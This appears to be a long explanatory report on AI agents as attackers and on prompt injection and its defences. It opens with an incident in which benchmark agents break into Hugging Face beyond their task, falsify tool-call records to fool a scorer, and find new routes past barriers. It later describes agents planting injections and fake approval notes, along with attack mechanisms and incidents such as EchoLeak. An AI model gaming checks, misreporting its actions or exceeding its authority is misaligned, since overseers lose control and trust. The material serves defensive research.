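METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many agents had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake. They had already worked out the flags by a shortcut, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

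The agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their assigned task but joined anyway, partly to help the others. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified records of tool calls. The cases it found were small tests, and whenever the agents gave a reason for tampering, it was to fool the scorer, not the people in charge.

These findings have limits. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove confidential material from the report. METR could not run the main model involved, and it had to rely on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to do much of the reading of some 1,300 very long transcripts. The counts are estimates, and the account of motives depends heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may omit some of what drove their behaviour.

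In an earlier incident, on 4 July, heavy traffic from agents knocked out the package service. The grid has a row for this harm, loss of availability, but there is no attacker to list, because no person wanted the outage and nothing suggests that the agents were trying to cause it.

### Reasons to treat the model as untrusted

OpenAI's technical report calls the agents' actions in July an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test, which sounds like a malfunction. It also calls them the first known case of a group of automated agents "acting offensively without authorization", which sounds like an attack.

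NIST has moved towards including such cases. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues excludes failures that involve no adversary. But in January 2026, a request for public comment in the Federal Register (2026) named three risks from AI agents: attacks through hostile data, models with deliberate backdoors, and models that nobody has tampered with but whose behaviour still threatens security. One example of the last is "specification gaming", in which a model satisfies the letter of its instructions in a way nobody intended.

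Well before the break-in, nccdavid had argued that designers should treat language models as potential threat actors. In this method, which NCC Group calls Models-As-Threat-Actors, a model can be an asset, a security control and an attacker in the same system. A model that reads attackers' text may do what the attackers want, even if it has no goals of its own, and nobody can rely on it to police itself. The system should therefore give the model only what an attacker would be allowed to have.

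Applied literally, that rule would prohibit email assistants, which have to read both strangers' messages and the user's private ones. Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2026), offers a looser comparison in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*. He suggests treating models like employees with access to important systems, because any capable actor, malicious or not, can make mistakes or be compromised. Companies give employees access but limit it, keep logs, and put the controls where employees can't change them. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, reports seven rules along these lines, summed up as "Trust the model the least".

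The comparison with employees is useful for designing permissions, but it probably understates the problem. Most employees would refuse to join a burglary if a colleague asked them to. A company that dismisses a dishonest employee also doesn't have to worry about copies of that person, whereas agents running on the same model may share the same weaknesses. It is therefore risky to have one copy check another, and Nadella warns against using opaque models to supervise other opaque models.

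The best argument from the July events for treating a model as an attacker is that the agents searched for ways around the barriers. OpenAI blocked their earlier routes on 5 and 6 July and restarted its tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had a new message board and a new way onto the internet. Ordinary faults don't search for ways around barriers, and standard reliability calculations assume that they won't.

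Suppose a system has two barriers that fail independently, and any attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past each. Getting past both in the same attempt takes a million attempts on average. But if an agent that gets past the first barrier can stay there and keep trying the second, the average falls to 2,000, or 1,000 for each barrier. Agents that share their discoveries can divide these attempts among themselves.

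### Reasons to treat such events as faults

The agents' behaviour had causes that OpenAI could have removed. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents also had no good way to give up. During earlier training, one agent had broken into a hidden part of its test environment, copied the answer and received a high reward for it, which made similar behaviour more likely. An analyst who lists the model as the attacker and goes straight to the barriers may never examine these causes.

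The model's behaviour also depended heavily on its operating conditions. When OpenAI later tested how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. A human attacker's intentions usually depend less on such conditions. OpenAI designed this test itself after the event, so the result is better evidence that conditions matter than that ChatGPT is safe.

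People had chances to stop the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. An internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but those on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI had built the test, trained the models and left them running, so it was not simply a victim, though describing the agents as the attackers can make it seem like one. Nadella's comparison doesn't excuse the operator either, since he argues that companies can't hand over responsibility for what models do on their behalf.

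The debate hardly matters for Hugging Face, which needed to remove an intruder from its servers either way. Its threat model can list "another company's agents" as an external attacker without settling their motives.

### What the choice changes

Treating the model as an attacker changes what an analyst assumes about controls. The analyst has to assume the model can do whatever its tools and credentials allow, including by combining them in ways nobody planned. The analyst also has to consider many agents working together, and can't fully trust a log the agents can alter. A control that worked last week needs testing again, preferably by someone trying to defeat it. OpenAI similarly advises other organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction.

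Calling the event a fault directs attention to what caused the behaviour and how often it occurs, under which instructions and after what kind of training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* says that to answer such questions, outside researchers would need to run the models, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and search the training data for earlier examples. Ideally, they would also remove parts of that data and train again to see what changed. This work might prevent the next incident, though little of it would help to catch a human intruder. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will be enough as agents become more capable.

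Treating every model as hostile makes products less useful, and a company may restrict a tool that would never have caused trouble. Treating failures as random can lead a company to measure a low failure rate in one setting and rely on it in another, where the tasks are harder or the agents can talk to each other. It is sensible to assume the model is an attacker when deciding what it may access, and to look for a fault when explaining what it did. An analyst can do both without settling whether the model has intentions.

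Suppose the email assistant sends a contract to an address it has never used before. A stranger's email may have contained the instruction, or somebody may have planted a backdoor in the model. Or perhaps nobody interfered, and the assistant sent the contract because the user had asked it to settle a delivery dispute and the carrier wanted proof. The earlier rule against sending attachments to unknown addresses would have stopped the message in all three cases, and the company can adopt it without knowing the cause. But the company needs to know the cause before deciding whether to screen incoming email, replace the model or change the assistant's instructions.

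## What is prompt injection, and why does it persist?

A stranger's email can make the assistant forward a contract because the model receives the stranger's words in the same form as the user's. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's email, the software adds each message to the token sequence that holds the system prompt and the user's request, and the model generates its response from the whole sequence.

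The software usually places markers between these parts to show where the user's request ends and an email begins. But the markers are tokens too, and although the model learned in training to take them into account, nothing forces it to. If the stranger's message contains an instruction, the model may generate a request to send the contract. The software then sends the contract, because the request looks exactly like one the user wanted.

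Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* that ordinary programs take different kinds of input through separate interfaces. An agent has no such separation. The model gives more weight to some earlier tokens than to others when it produces each new token, and injected text can draw weight away from the system prompt.

The programmer Simon Willison named the problem prompt injection in September 2022. The attacker was then usually someone typing into an application. In 2023 Greshake and colleagues described attacks through content that the application fetches, such as web pages, so the attacker never has to use the application. Of the attack papers that Wang and colleagues had collected by October 2025, 20 dealt with this indirect form and 17 with the direct one.

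Research that Willison summarised in June 2026 helps to explain why the markers don't work better. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that models judge who wrote a passage more by its style than by the markers around it. A user could write a false statement of policy in the clipped style of a model's private reasoning, and some models would act on it as if it were their own conclusion. When the researchers reworded such passages to remove that style but keep the meaning, the attacks' average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

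### A formal definition

The most precise definition so far comes from Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), which presents a taxonomy of prompt injections named PIAtlas. They write the context as

C = ⟨s, u, d⟩,

where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is a set of data segments. The data segments can include retrieved documents, web pages, tool outputs, stored memories and replies from other agents. The model should follow the instructions in s and u, and use d only as information.

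The attacker writes a text x, which is k tokens long and uses the model's vocabulary V. Placing x in the context produces an altered context, T(C, x). The injection is direct if x is in the user's message u, and indirect if it is in one of the data segments d. In either case, x has to work by getting the model to treat it as an instruction with high authority. If R is the model's response and O is the attacker's objective, the attacker wants to reach

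sup over x ∈ Vᵏ of Pr[JUDGE(R, O) = true], where R ~ LLM(T(C, x)).

JUDGE is a fixed yes-or-no test of whether the response achieves the objective while breaking the system's rules. "Sup" means the highest success probability any text of that length can reach.

The definition uses a probability because the same context can produce different responses. A low probability may be enough for an attacker who can try many times. If an email works 2% of the time and the attacker sends it to 100 users, the chance that it works at least once is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, assuming the attempts are independent. As with attacks on classifiers, testing can't establish the worst case, because nobody can try every possible text.

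Damianakis and Psounis also summarise how much authority AI companies want their models to give each source of text:

| Authority | Source of the text |
|---|---|
| Absolute | The model developer's hard rules and safety training |
| Full | The system prompt of the platform or provider |
| High | The application developer's prompt, and most tool definitions |
| Medium | The user's message and settings |
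| Low or none | The model's own earlier replies and working notes, depending on the company |
| None | Tool outputs, retrieved documents, web pages, uploaded files, messages from sub-agents, automatically stored memories, text quoted in a user's message, and tool descriptions supplied through the Model Context Protocol |

By default, text from a lower tier should never override an instruction from a higher one, however official it sounds. The tiers combine several companies' documents and are not an industry standard. They describe what a model should do, which it has to learn from training. Users of the email assistant may be surprised that a supplier's letter has no authority even when they paste it into their own message, which does have authority.

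### Injection and jailbreak

A jailbreak targets the model's safety training, whereas a prompt injection overrides instructions from an application or user. Someone who makes a shop's support bot recommend a competitor, or gets a translation tool to write code, has injected a prompt without making the model do anything its developer considers dangerous. The "grandma" exploit asks a model to play a grandmother who tells stories about forbidden subjects. If the user sends it to a model that has no system prompt, it is a jailbreak but not an injection, because there are no instructions to override.

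An attack can be both a prompt injection and a jailbreak, as when a web page contains a harmful request that the model would refuse if its own user made it. Usage of these terms varies. Google's threat researchers, for example, describe direct injection as a user "jailbreaking" a chatbot.

The difference matters for the email assistant because a model that resists every jailbreak can still forward the contract. Safety training doesn't teach it to refuse such an ordinary request.

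### Attacks without an injected instruction

In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger attacked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in its "auto mode", where a separate model checks actions before they run. As Willison recounts, Rehberger got the agent to download and unpack an archive. The agent then ran ordinary-looking code that relied on a standard component of the programming language, but the computer loaded a file from the archive instead of that component. Rehberger reported that this worked 80% of the time. In a few runs the agent detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but the checking model blocked the agent's command.

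Willison first treated this as prompt injection. A reader pointed out that the model had never followed any malicious instruction from the website, and on 30 August Willison agreed and called it a "confused environment attack" instead.

The PIAtlas definition also excludes this case, but only because its wording requires the model to treat x as an instruction. The formula alone would count any text that leads to the attacker's objective. In addition, the harmful file did its damage when the computer ran it, whether or not the model had read it, and C contains only what the model reads.

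Other attacks fall outside the definition too. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome, a browser assistant that can read a user's email and calendar. The assistant waits for a click before starting one of nine built-in tasks but does not check that the click came from a person. Another browser extension can forge the click with six lines of code. Earlier in the year, people took over well-known Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support bot to link a new email address to each account. Willison thought this hardly qualified as an injection, since Meta had connected the bot to its account recovery system and the attackers only had to ask.

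These threats belong in the threat model because they can do the same damage as planted instructions. A company that tests its assistant only for obedience to planted instructions would miss all of them, and a model that perfectly distinguished instructions from data would not prevent them.

### Six ways to make a model comply

Damianakis and Psounis sort injections by how the attacker constructs the text. They hold the request fixed (for example, "send the meeting notes to this outside address") and consider what else in the message could change the model's decision. They identify six mechanisms, and one attack can use several of them.

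| Mechanism | What the attacker changes | How it might appear in an email to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | The message adds a step to the task the user set |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | The message imitates a system notice or the result of a tool |
| Obfuscation | How easily a checker can read the text | The instruction is in code or an unusual language |
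| Social engineering | The reason to comply | The writer claims to be the user's manager and in a hurry |
| Scenario framing | The situation | The message claims that the assistant is taking part in a game with its own rules |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | The message demands a fixed format that leaves no room to refuse |

Of 4,663 attack templates from public test sets, 99% used instruction manipulation, 35% used structural spoofing and only 5% used obfuscation. When people attacked a simulated email assistant with working defences, 69% of their templates used obfuscation, so the public sets are a poor guide to what a determined attacker does.

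Damianakis and Psounis also examined thirteen publicly disclosed incidents, and none needed more than three mechanisms. The EchoLeak email, which could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak company data, used two. Its instructions were addressed to the human recipient and phrased as routine steps, which helped it past a filter that looked for commands to an AI. It also asked the reader not to mention the email, citing compliance. In many of the incidents, the clever part was hiding the text or getting the data out, which the six mechanisms are not meant to cover.

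Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that the choice of six mechanisms is a judgement. They checked it against 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and found none that required a seventh. That is reassuring, but they did the sorting themselves, and about half of the categories concerned something other than construction.

### Tool descriptions, memory and messages between agents

Early accounts of indirect injection focused on web pages and emails. Agents now read several other kinds of text that a stranger may have influenced. Damianakis and Psounis regard these as new routes for familiar attacks. That fairly describes the attacks' wording, but the routes matter to a threat model because they change when the harm occurs and how easily anyone can trace it.

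The Model Context Protocol is a standard way to connect models to outside tools. Each tool comes with a written description, which the software puts in the model's context so that the model knows when to use the tool. A malicious description can therefore influence the model even if it never uses that tool. If the email assistant's user adds a calendar tool from an unknown supplier, that supplier can put text in the model's context in every session. This is why the table above gives such descriptions no authority, although most other tool definitions have more authority than the user.

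Stored memory lets an injection outlast the conversation it arrived in. Many assistants save notes about the user and add them to later contexts. If the assistant saves a stranger's emailed claim that contracts always go to a certain address, the claim may return weeks later as one of the assistant's own notes, and the original email may be gone by then.

Documents can also serve as a kind of memory for injected instructions. In July 2026 Willison described an attack on Microsoft's Copilot for Word that Håkon Måløy had found. Hidden instructions in a source document make Copilot alter the new document and copy the instructions into it, so the new document can infect others. Microsoft had 144 days to respond before Måløy published, but there was still no fix for the whole class of attack.

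Injected instructions can also reach an agent through its own summaries. When the agent's context is nearly full, the software has the model summarise it and continue from the summary. OpenAI found that a model in training had added instructions to one of these summaries, telling itself that it did not answer to corporations or governments. OpenAI saw no change in the model's behaviour as it continued its task, and described such cases as extremely rare. By the PIAtlas definition this isn't an injection, because no attacker wrote the text. But software that trusts a summary because the model wrote it would also trust one that repeats an attacker's instruction.

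Messages between agents cause a similar problem. Suppose the assistant has a sub-agent read the inbox and report back. The main agent never sees the stranger's email, only the sub-agent's report, which may not distinguish the stranger's words from the sub-agent's own. An agent can also write the injection itself. In July 2026, during tests by AISI, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. It planted an injection in a bug report for other coding agents to find, and left a fake message for the next AI agent claiming that the change had been approved. AISI reported that the attempts failed.

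### How common is it?

Researchers have demonstrated many injections against real products, but there are fewer known cases of attackers using them. A case from early 2026 involved Cline, a coding assistant whose developers used an AI agent to sort bug reports. Anyone could file a report, and the software put the report's title into the agent's context. Adnan Khan found that a title written to look like an error message could make the agent install a package of the attacker's choice.

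The sorting agent had no access to the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline, but it shared a store of temporary files with the process that built each night's release. An attacker could plant files there, wait for the release process to load them, and then steal its credentials. Khan reported the problem, but Cline did not deal with it promptly, and an anonymous attacker published a tampered version. It only installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers, but the attacker could have installed something much worse.

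In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for prompt injections, using 3,963 known phrases, and checked the matches. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. These pages belonged to 285 hosts (roughly, separate sites).

The sites' own operators had placed 80.6% of these injections, often to detect AI systems or keep them from using the sites' content. Only 1.8% were in comments and similar contributions from users. In the wider dataset, which included some injections from other sources, about 70% were in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display.

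The injections rarely worked. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, the highest success rate was 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the text kept the page's structure, between 0.2% and 1.1% succeeded. These trials asked for summaries of web pages, so they provide little evidence about agents that can send money or files. The search also relied on familiar phrases, which a careful attacker would avoid, and did not cover private email. The prevalence figure is therefore probably too low, and it provides almost no information about attacks on a particular company.

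Google ran similar searches on several versions of the same public archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It did not report the number of cases, so the rise may be from a small base. Most of what Google found was pranks or attempts to win favourable mentions from AI assistants or keep them away. The few attempts to steal data were crude.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint saw signs of more organisation, because identical templates on several domains suggested shared tools. That is possible, but templates can also spread because people copy jokes. In the data that Khodayari and colleagues collected, the template on the most pages was only a request for random numbers, and it appeared on 373 hosts.

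Some campaigns do aim to make money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two that the security company Zscaler found. In one, a fake documentation page told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency to fix an error. Zscaler tested the page on an agent running on each of 26 models, and four of them made the payment. The other campaign promoted a fake copy of a cryptocurrency site. Two models accepted it as genuine, but neither did when Zscaler also gave them the real site for comparison.

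The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 also involved an AI tool, but the established facts do not amount to prompt injection. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) retells the company's account. In June, an employee who wanted an AI coding tool clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded tampered software. In September, a fake recruiter persuaded another engineer to install a malicious "assignment". The attacker then used one of Binance's internal AI tools from the compromised machine.

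According to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, this happened on 20 October and helped the attacker reach two more engineers' computers. The security executive Ori Segal told the newspaper that none of the other steps needed an AI model. An attacker who controls an employee's computer can give a tool instructions as that employee, without hiding them in data. The theft is therefore better evidence about stolen access than about prompt injection, and the headline about vibe coding (having AI write one's software) is exaggerated.

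### Why is there no fix?

Many security engineers first understood prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on databases. SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. If a website inserts a visitor's text directly into an SQL command, the visitor can type text that the database runs as part of the command, and may be able to copy or change everything in the database.

Parameterised queries fix SQL injection. The website gives the database the command and the visitor's entry separately, so the database never interprets the entry as a command. Websites widely adopted such protections only after about a decade of breaches, but the attack is now rare.

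In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued against the analogy with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. David C points out that a database handles commands and data differently, so engineers can enforce the separation. A language model only predicts the next token, so it makes no such distinction for engineers to enforce. Training the model to prefer real instructions, or marking which text is data, can reduce the risk but can't guarantee that separation.

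David C prefers an older idea from computer security, the confused deputy. This is a program that someone with fewer privileges gets to use its privileges on their behalf. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", so developers should assume that some attacks will succeed. The worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. If a company can't accept the remaining risk, it may have to do that job without a language model.

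The first part of this argument is strong. No equivalent of the parameterised query exists for language models, and the companies that sell these models largely agree. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on."

The inference from "no guarantee" to "inherently confusable" is weaker. "It only predicts the next token" describes everything a language model does, including tasks it does very reliably. People also receive instructions and information in the same language, and most office workers can read a stranger's letter without following instructions in it. How often a model gets confused is an empirical question, and recent models have done well. In a public challenge that Willison reported in June 2026, about 6,000 emails failed to get a secret out of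 an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three newer models in auto mode.

Those results justify less confidence than they may seem to. Even if the 720 attempts had been independent and typical of real attacks, zero successes would still be compatible with a true rate of about 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker who sent a thousand emails would expect about four to work. But the attempts came from only 72 scenarios, and real attackers choose whatever works best. Rehberger's attack on auto mode, which appeared the same month as Anthropic's results, succeeded by a route that a test of planted instructions would not cover.

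Another argument for why prompt injection persists doesn't depend on how models work. Wang and colleagues point out that agents often have to let what they read determine what they do, and that most tests leave out such tasks. A coding agent should follow the project's setup instructions, and the email assistant may have to follow the carrier's website to rebook a delivery. Suppose the website says that rebooking requires a copy of the contract. Correctly identifying who wrote each sentence wouldn't show whether this was a reasonable requirement or an attempt to steal the contract. Labelling text as instructions or data can't settle that either, because the user wants the assistant to act on some of the data.

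This seems a better reason to expect the problem to last than the one about tokens, and it also makes the confused deputy a better analogy than SQL injection. A website never needs to execute what a visitor enters, but a deputy's job is to act on other people's requests, so it is more useful to ask what it may do for each of them. David C reports a simple rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Applied strictly, this rule has the same drawback as NCC Group's similar one, because the email assistant could no longer use the rest of the mailbox to answer a stranger's message.

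## How can the damage from prompt injection be limited?

An engineer can assume that the email assistant will sometimes obey a stranger's instructions, however well its developer trained it, and work out what it could still do when that happens. The software around the model is ordinary code, so it can block a forbidden tool call every time, whatever the model has read.

The simplest precaution is to avoid combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker may have written, and a way to send information out. Willison (2025) warned against this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. An attacker can tell an agent with all three to fetch the data and pass it on, but the theft fails if any one is missing.

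The email assistant has all three properties by design, because the mailbox is private, anyone can write to it, and the assistant sends mail. Outgoing channels are easy to overlook, because an image or a link can carry data in its web address, as in the EchoLeak attack. Willison listed more than a dozen products in which people had demonstrated such thefts, and noted that vendors usually responded by closing the outgoing channel. But users who combine tools from different suppliers can recreate the problem themselves. GitHub's connector for AI agents had all three on its own, since it could read public bug reports, read private code and publish changes.

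Willison's rule covers only data theft, but an instruction to delete the mailbox needs no outgoing channel. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the last property to any change of state, and allows an unsupervised agent at most two of the three properties in one session. The company could let the assistant read only email from trusted senders, cut it off from private data, or restrict it to trusted recipients and drafts that the user has checked.

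Either rule is easy to apply because an analyst needs only a list of the agent's tools, not measurements of how the model behaves. But both rules are coarse. An agent with no private data can still send spam on a stranger's instructions, a risk that Meta's rule does not cover. And if a company's product needs all three properties, the only guidance the company gets is to supervise it. More precise designs remove a property only when it is dangerous, or check individual tool calls.

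### What should count as a leak?

The classical standard for such designs is noninterference, which requires that nothing an attacker receives depends on the user's secrets, whatever the attacker sends. This is too strict for a useful agent. If Alice wants her assistant to answer meeting requests with her free hours, the answers have to depend on her calendar. She could write a policy stating what the assistant may release, but she would need one for every task.

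Counting every obeyed injection as a breach overstates the damage. If a stranger writes "send your calendar" and the assistant obeys, the stranger learns only what an ordinary meeting request would have revealed.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares the agent with a reference agent that never obeys untrusted content. Both follow the same plan, which a trusted planner fixes before the agent reads anything untrusted. Both run under the same runtime monitor, a trusted component outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call. The real agent is "relatively secure" if it has no leaks beyond those of the reference agent.

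To make this exact, take two runs, r₁ and r₂, in which the user's secrets are σ₁ and σ₂. The runs leak this pair of secrets if the attacker does the same thing in both but sees different results:

Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂).

For every pair that the real agent leaks, the reference agent must have two runs, with the same secrets and starting memory, that leak it too. The attacker may send the reference agent a different message from the one that made the real agent leak the pair.

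That freedom determines the result in Dongol's Meeting Reply example, in which Alice has authorised her agent to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injection makes the agent send it in response to an email that requests nothing. The attacker can then tell a calendar with a free Monday from one with a free Tuesday, but a genuine request would have got the same calendar from the reference agent, so the injection adds no leak. In the Reset Code example, the agent also holds a private reset code, and the injection asks for that as well. The reference agent would not reveal the code in response to any email, so relative security fails here but not in Meeting Reply, even though the model obeyed the attacker in both.

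Dongol points out a gap in the definition. A help desk agent might tell callers whether a guessed four-digit PIN is correct. A run without an injection reveals only whether one guess is correct. An injection that reveals the whole PIN would still satisfy the definition, because for any two PINs there is a guess that distinguishes them. Dongol's stricter version, in which the reference agent's input can't depend on the secrets, rejects this agent.

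Relative security also does not measure usefulness, so a monitor that refuses every call passes. Removing a permission can make a passing system fail, because it may remove the honest disclosure that made the injected disclosure acceptable.

### Revoking tools after an untrusted read

In Leaky Summariser, Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her private account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. The email contains an instruction to open a page on the attacker's site with the account number in the address, and the agent follows it. The plan doesn't include opening a page, so the reference agent reveals nothing. Relative security fails because Alice's agent reveals more than the reference agent does.

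Fenced Summariser has the same plan, but the monitor revokes the page-opening tool as soon as the agent reads the email. Dongol calls this revocation a fence. The model can still request the page, but the monitor blocks the request, so the attacker sees nothing.

The position of the fence matters. In three further examples, the plan itself tells the monitor to lock the Send tool:

| Example | Order of steps | Result |
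|---|---|---|
| Late Fence | Read the email, read a secret, lock | The model can send the secret before the lock |
| Middle Fence | Read the email, lock, read the secret | The new secret is safe, but the model can send private data already in memory |
| Early Fence | Lock, then read the email | The model has no chance to send anything |

Dongol's fence theorem generalises the safe case. The agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if the monitor revokes every tool that an injection can call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted data, and never restores any of them. This holds however well or badly the model resists injections. In the proof, the reference agent waits whenever the monitor silently refuses an injected call and matches every other step exactly, so the attacker sees the same thing from both agents. Dongol produced the proofs with help from Claude, and the proof assistant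 Isabelle checked them.

The theorem depends on several conditions:

- Each injection produces a single tool call. An injected program could instead overwrite a value that the plan later sends.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. A model that looks at a secret or at the monitor's refusals to decide when to obey is not covered.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the allowed calls, but not their timing or any refusals. A difference in the number of messages doesn't count as a leak by itself.
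- Trusted software carries out the plan, and the model can reach tools and untrusted content only through the monitor.
- The run ends. For an agent that runs indefinitely, the model must also not be able to go on obeying forever. The monitor may restore tools in that case, but only with a fresh session that clears everything the model kept from untrusted text.

An assistant with long-term memory easily breaks the last condition. In the 2024 SpAIware attack, a web page or document made ChatGPT store an instruction in its memory. That instruction then made ChatGPT leak the user's messages through image URLs in every later conversation. Dongol shows that treating the memory as untrusted restores the guarantee, but an assistant that loads its memory at the start of each session would then lose the fenced tools almost immediately.

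Dongol also excludes hijacking, where an injection causes harm without leaking anything, so an agent that deletes the mailbox or pays a false invoice may still satisfy the definition. The theorem also does not cover systems of several agents, mistakes by the planner, or tools whose replies depend on the request, such as a search engine run by the attacker.

The theorem does not cover agents whose model chooses every call as it goes, because they have no fixed plan and therefore no reference agent to compare them with. This is the most important exclusion for the email assistant, which works this way. Its company would have to redesign it before the theorem applied to it. Even then, a fence on sending would prevent the assistant from answering the supplier, because it has to read the supplier's message first.

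### Keeping the planner away from the text

Another design lets the agent keep its tools but prevents untrusted content from determining how it uses them. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes a privileged model that takes the user's request and has the tools, and a quarantined model that reads untrusted content and has no tools. Ordinary software passes material between them.

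If the user wants a summary of the latest email, the privileged model instructs the software to fetch the email. The software stores the text as $VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1, the quarantined model writes one, and the software stores it as $VAR2 and shows it to the user. The privileged model never receives the text of the email or the summary. It may receive the quarantined model's output only if the software can verify it, for example when the output is one category from a fixed list.

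An injection can still corrupt a value. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives an example from Google DeepMind researchers. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, using the address in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find the address and send the document to it. But an injection in the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, so the document goes to the attacker.

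Google DeepMind designed CaMeL to address this problem. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program, and a special interpreter runs it while recording which values each value came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an injection can then only change the value of a variable, and that policies check the variable's tags before each tool call. Bob's address came from the notes, so a policy that allows sending only to trusted recipients would stop the message or prompt the user.

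CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow labelling. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) sets out the usual scheme, in which one label marks data as trusted or untrusted and another marks it as public or secret. A value computed from several others takes the most restrictive labels among them, so a summary of private notes and a stranger's email is both secret and untrusted. The software can then refuse to put an untrusted value in the recipient field, or a secret value in a message to an outsider. FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), enforces such policies.

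In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) move the check to before the program runs. Their agent writes code in Scala, and the compiler rejects any program whose computations on classified data could also write to a file or use the network. An injection may still manipulate the model, but the model's code has to pass the same check.

Labels can block harmless messages and still miss leaks. In one of Dongol's examples, a quarantined model writes a reply using a stranger's email and the user's private notes. Because the reply depends on the notes, the monitor blocks it, even when the model worked as intended and quoted nothing private. In another example, the plan sends 1 or 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are public and pass the check, but an injection can make the answer depend on the notes, so the attacker learns one bit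 of them.

CaMeL's strict mode is designed to close this gap by also labelling values according to the conditions that led to them. This causes "label creep" in an agent that revises its plan after every observation. As *Trident* (2026) explains, each new decision depends on everything the agent has read so far, so the labels only become more restrictive and the task soon stalls.

A planner that never sees untrusted text can't follow a plan contained in it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) concludes that the dual-model design has no solution for tasks whose steps come from the untrusted data. Wang and colleagues found that 34 of the 41 defences they examined could not handle such tasks.

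The Trident system relaxes the separation by a measured amount. Its planner may ask the quarantined model questions that have a fixed set of answers. Whether an email contains an invoice costs 1 bit, and which of three known vendors sent it costs log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Free text stays sealed. The administrator sets budgets of β bits for these answers and σ bits for feedback such as "that call failed". With everything else fixed, an attacker can then steer the agent into at most

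2^(β + σ)

different visible courses of action. With no budget at all, the attacker can't change the course of action. But typical runs on the hardest tasks used about 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for feedback, and budgets of 20 and 5 bits already allow about 34 million courses of action. A single bit is also enough to choose a harmful action if the rules permit one. The budget is therefore most useful as a supplement to strict rules about calls.

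### Asking the user

User approval can let an agent use a tool after it has read untrusted text, but the protection depends on what the approval covers. In Dongol's Tool Approval example, the agent reads an email and Alice approves a reply, which permits the next use of the Send tool. If the model follows instructions injected in the email just after she approves, the injected call uses her approval to send private data, and the monitor then refuses the reply she wanted to send.

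In Call Approval, Alice approves the exact message, so the monitor blocks any other. This is secure against an attacker who sees only the messages, provided the model can't obey injected instructions forever. An attacker who can also time the messages may learn whether the private data matches the approved reply, because if it does, the injected call goes through and the reply arrives one step early. That reveals almost nothing about a long password, but it could reveal a secret that is either "yes" or "no".

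Approval also depends on a person reading the requests. Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. The tests in *Trident* suggest that they would do so because few requests reveal an attack. Across four models, Trident asked for approval about once per attacked run on tasks that depended on untrusted content, and only 5.7% to 8.8% of those requests showed the attacker's call.

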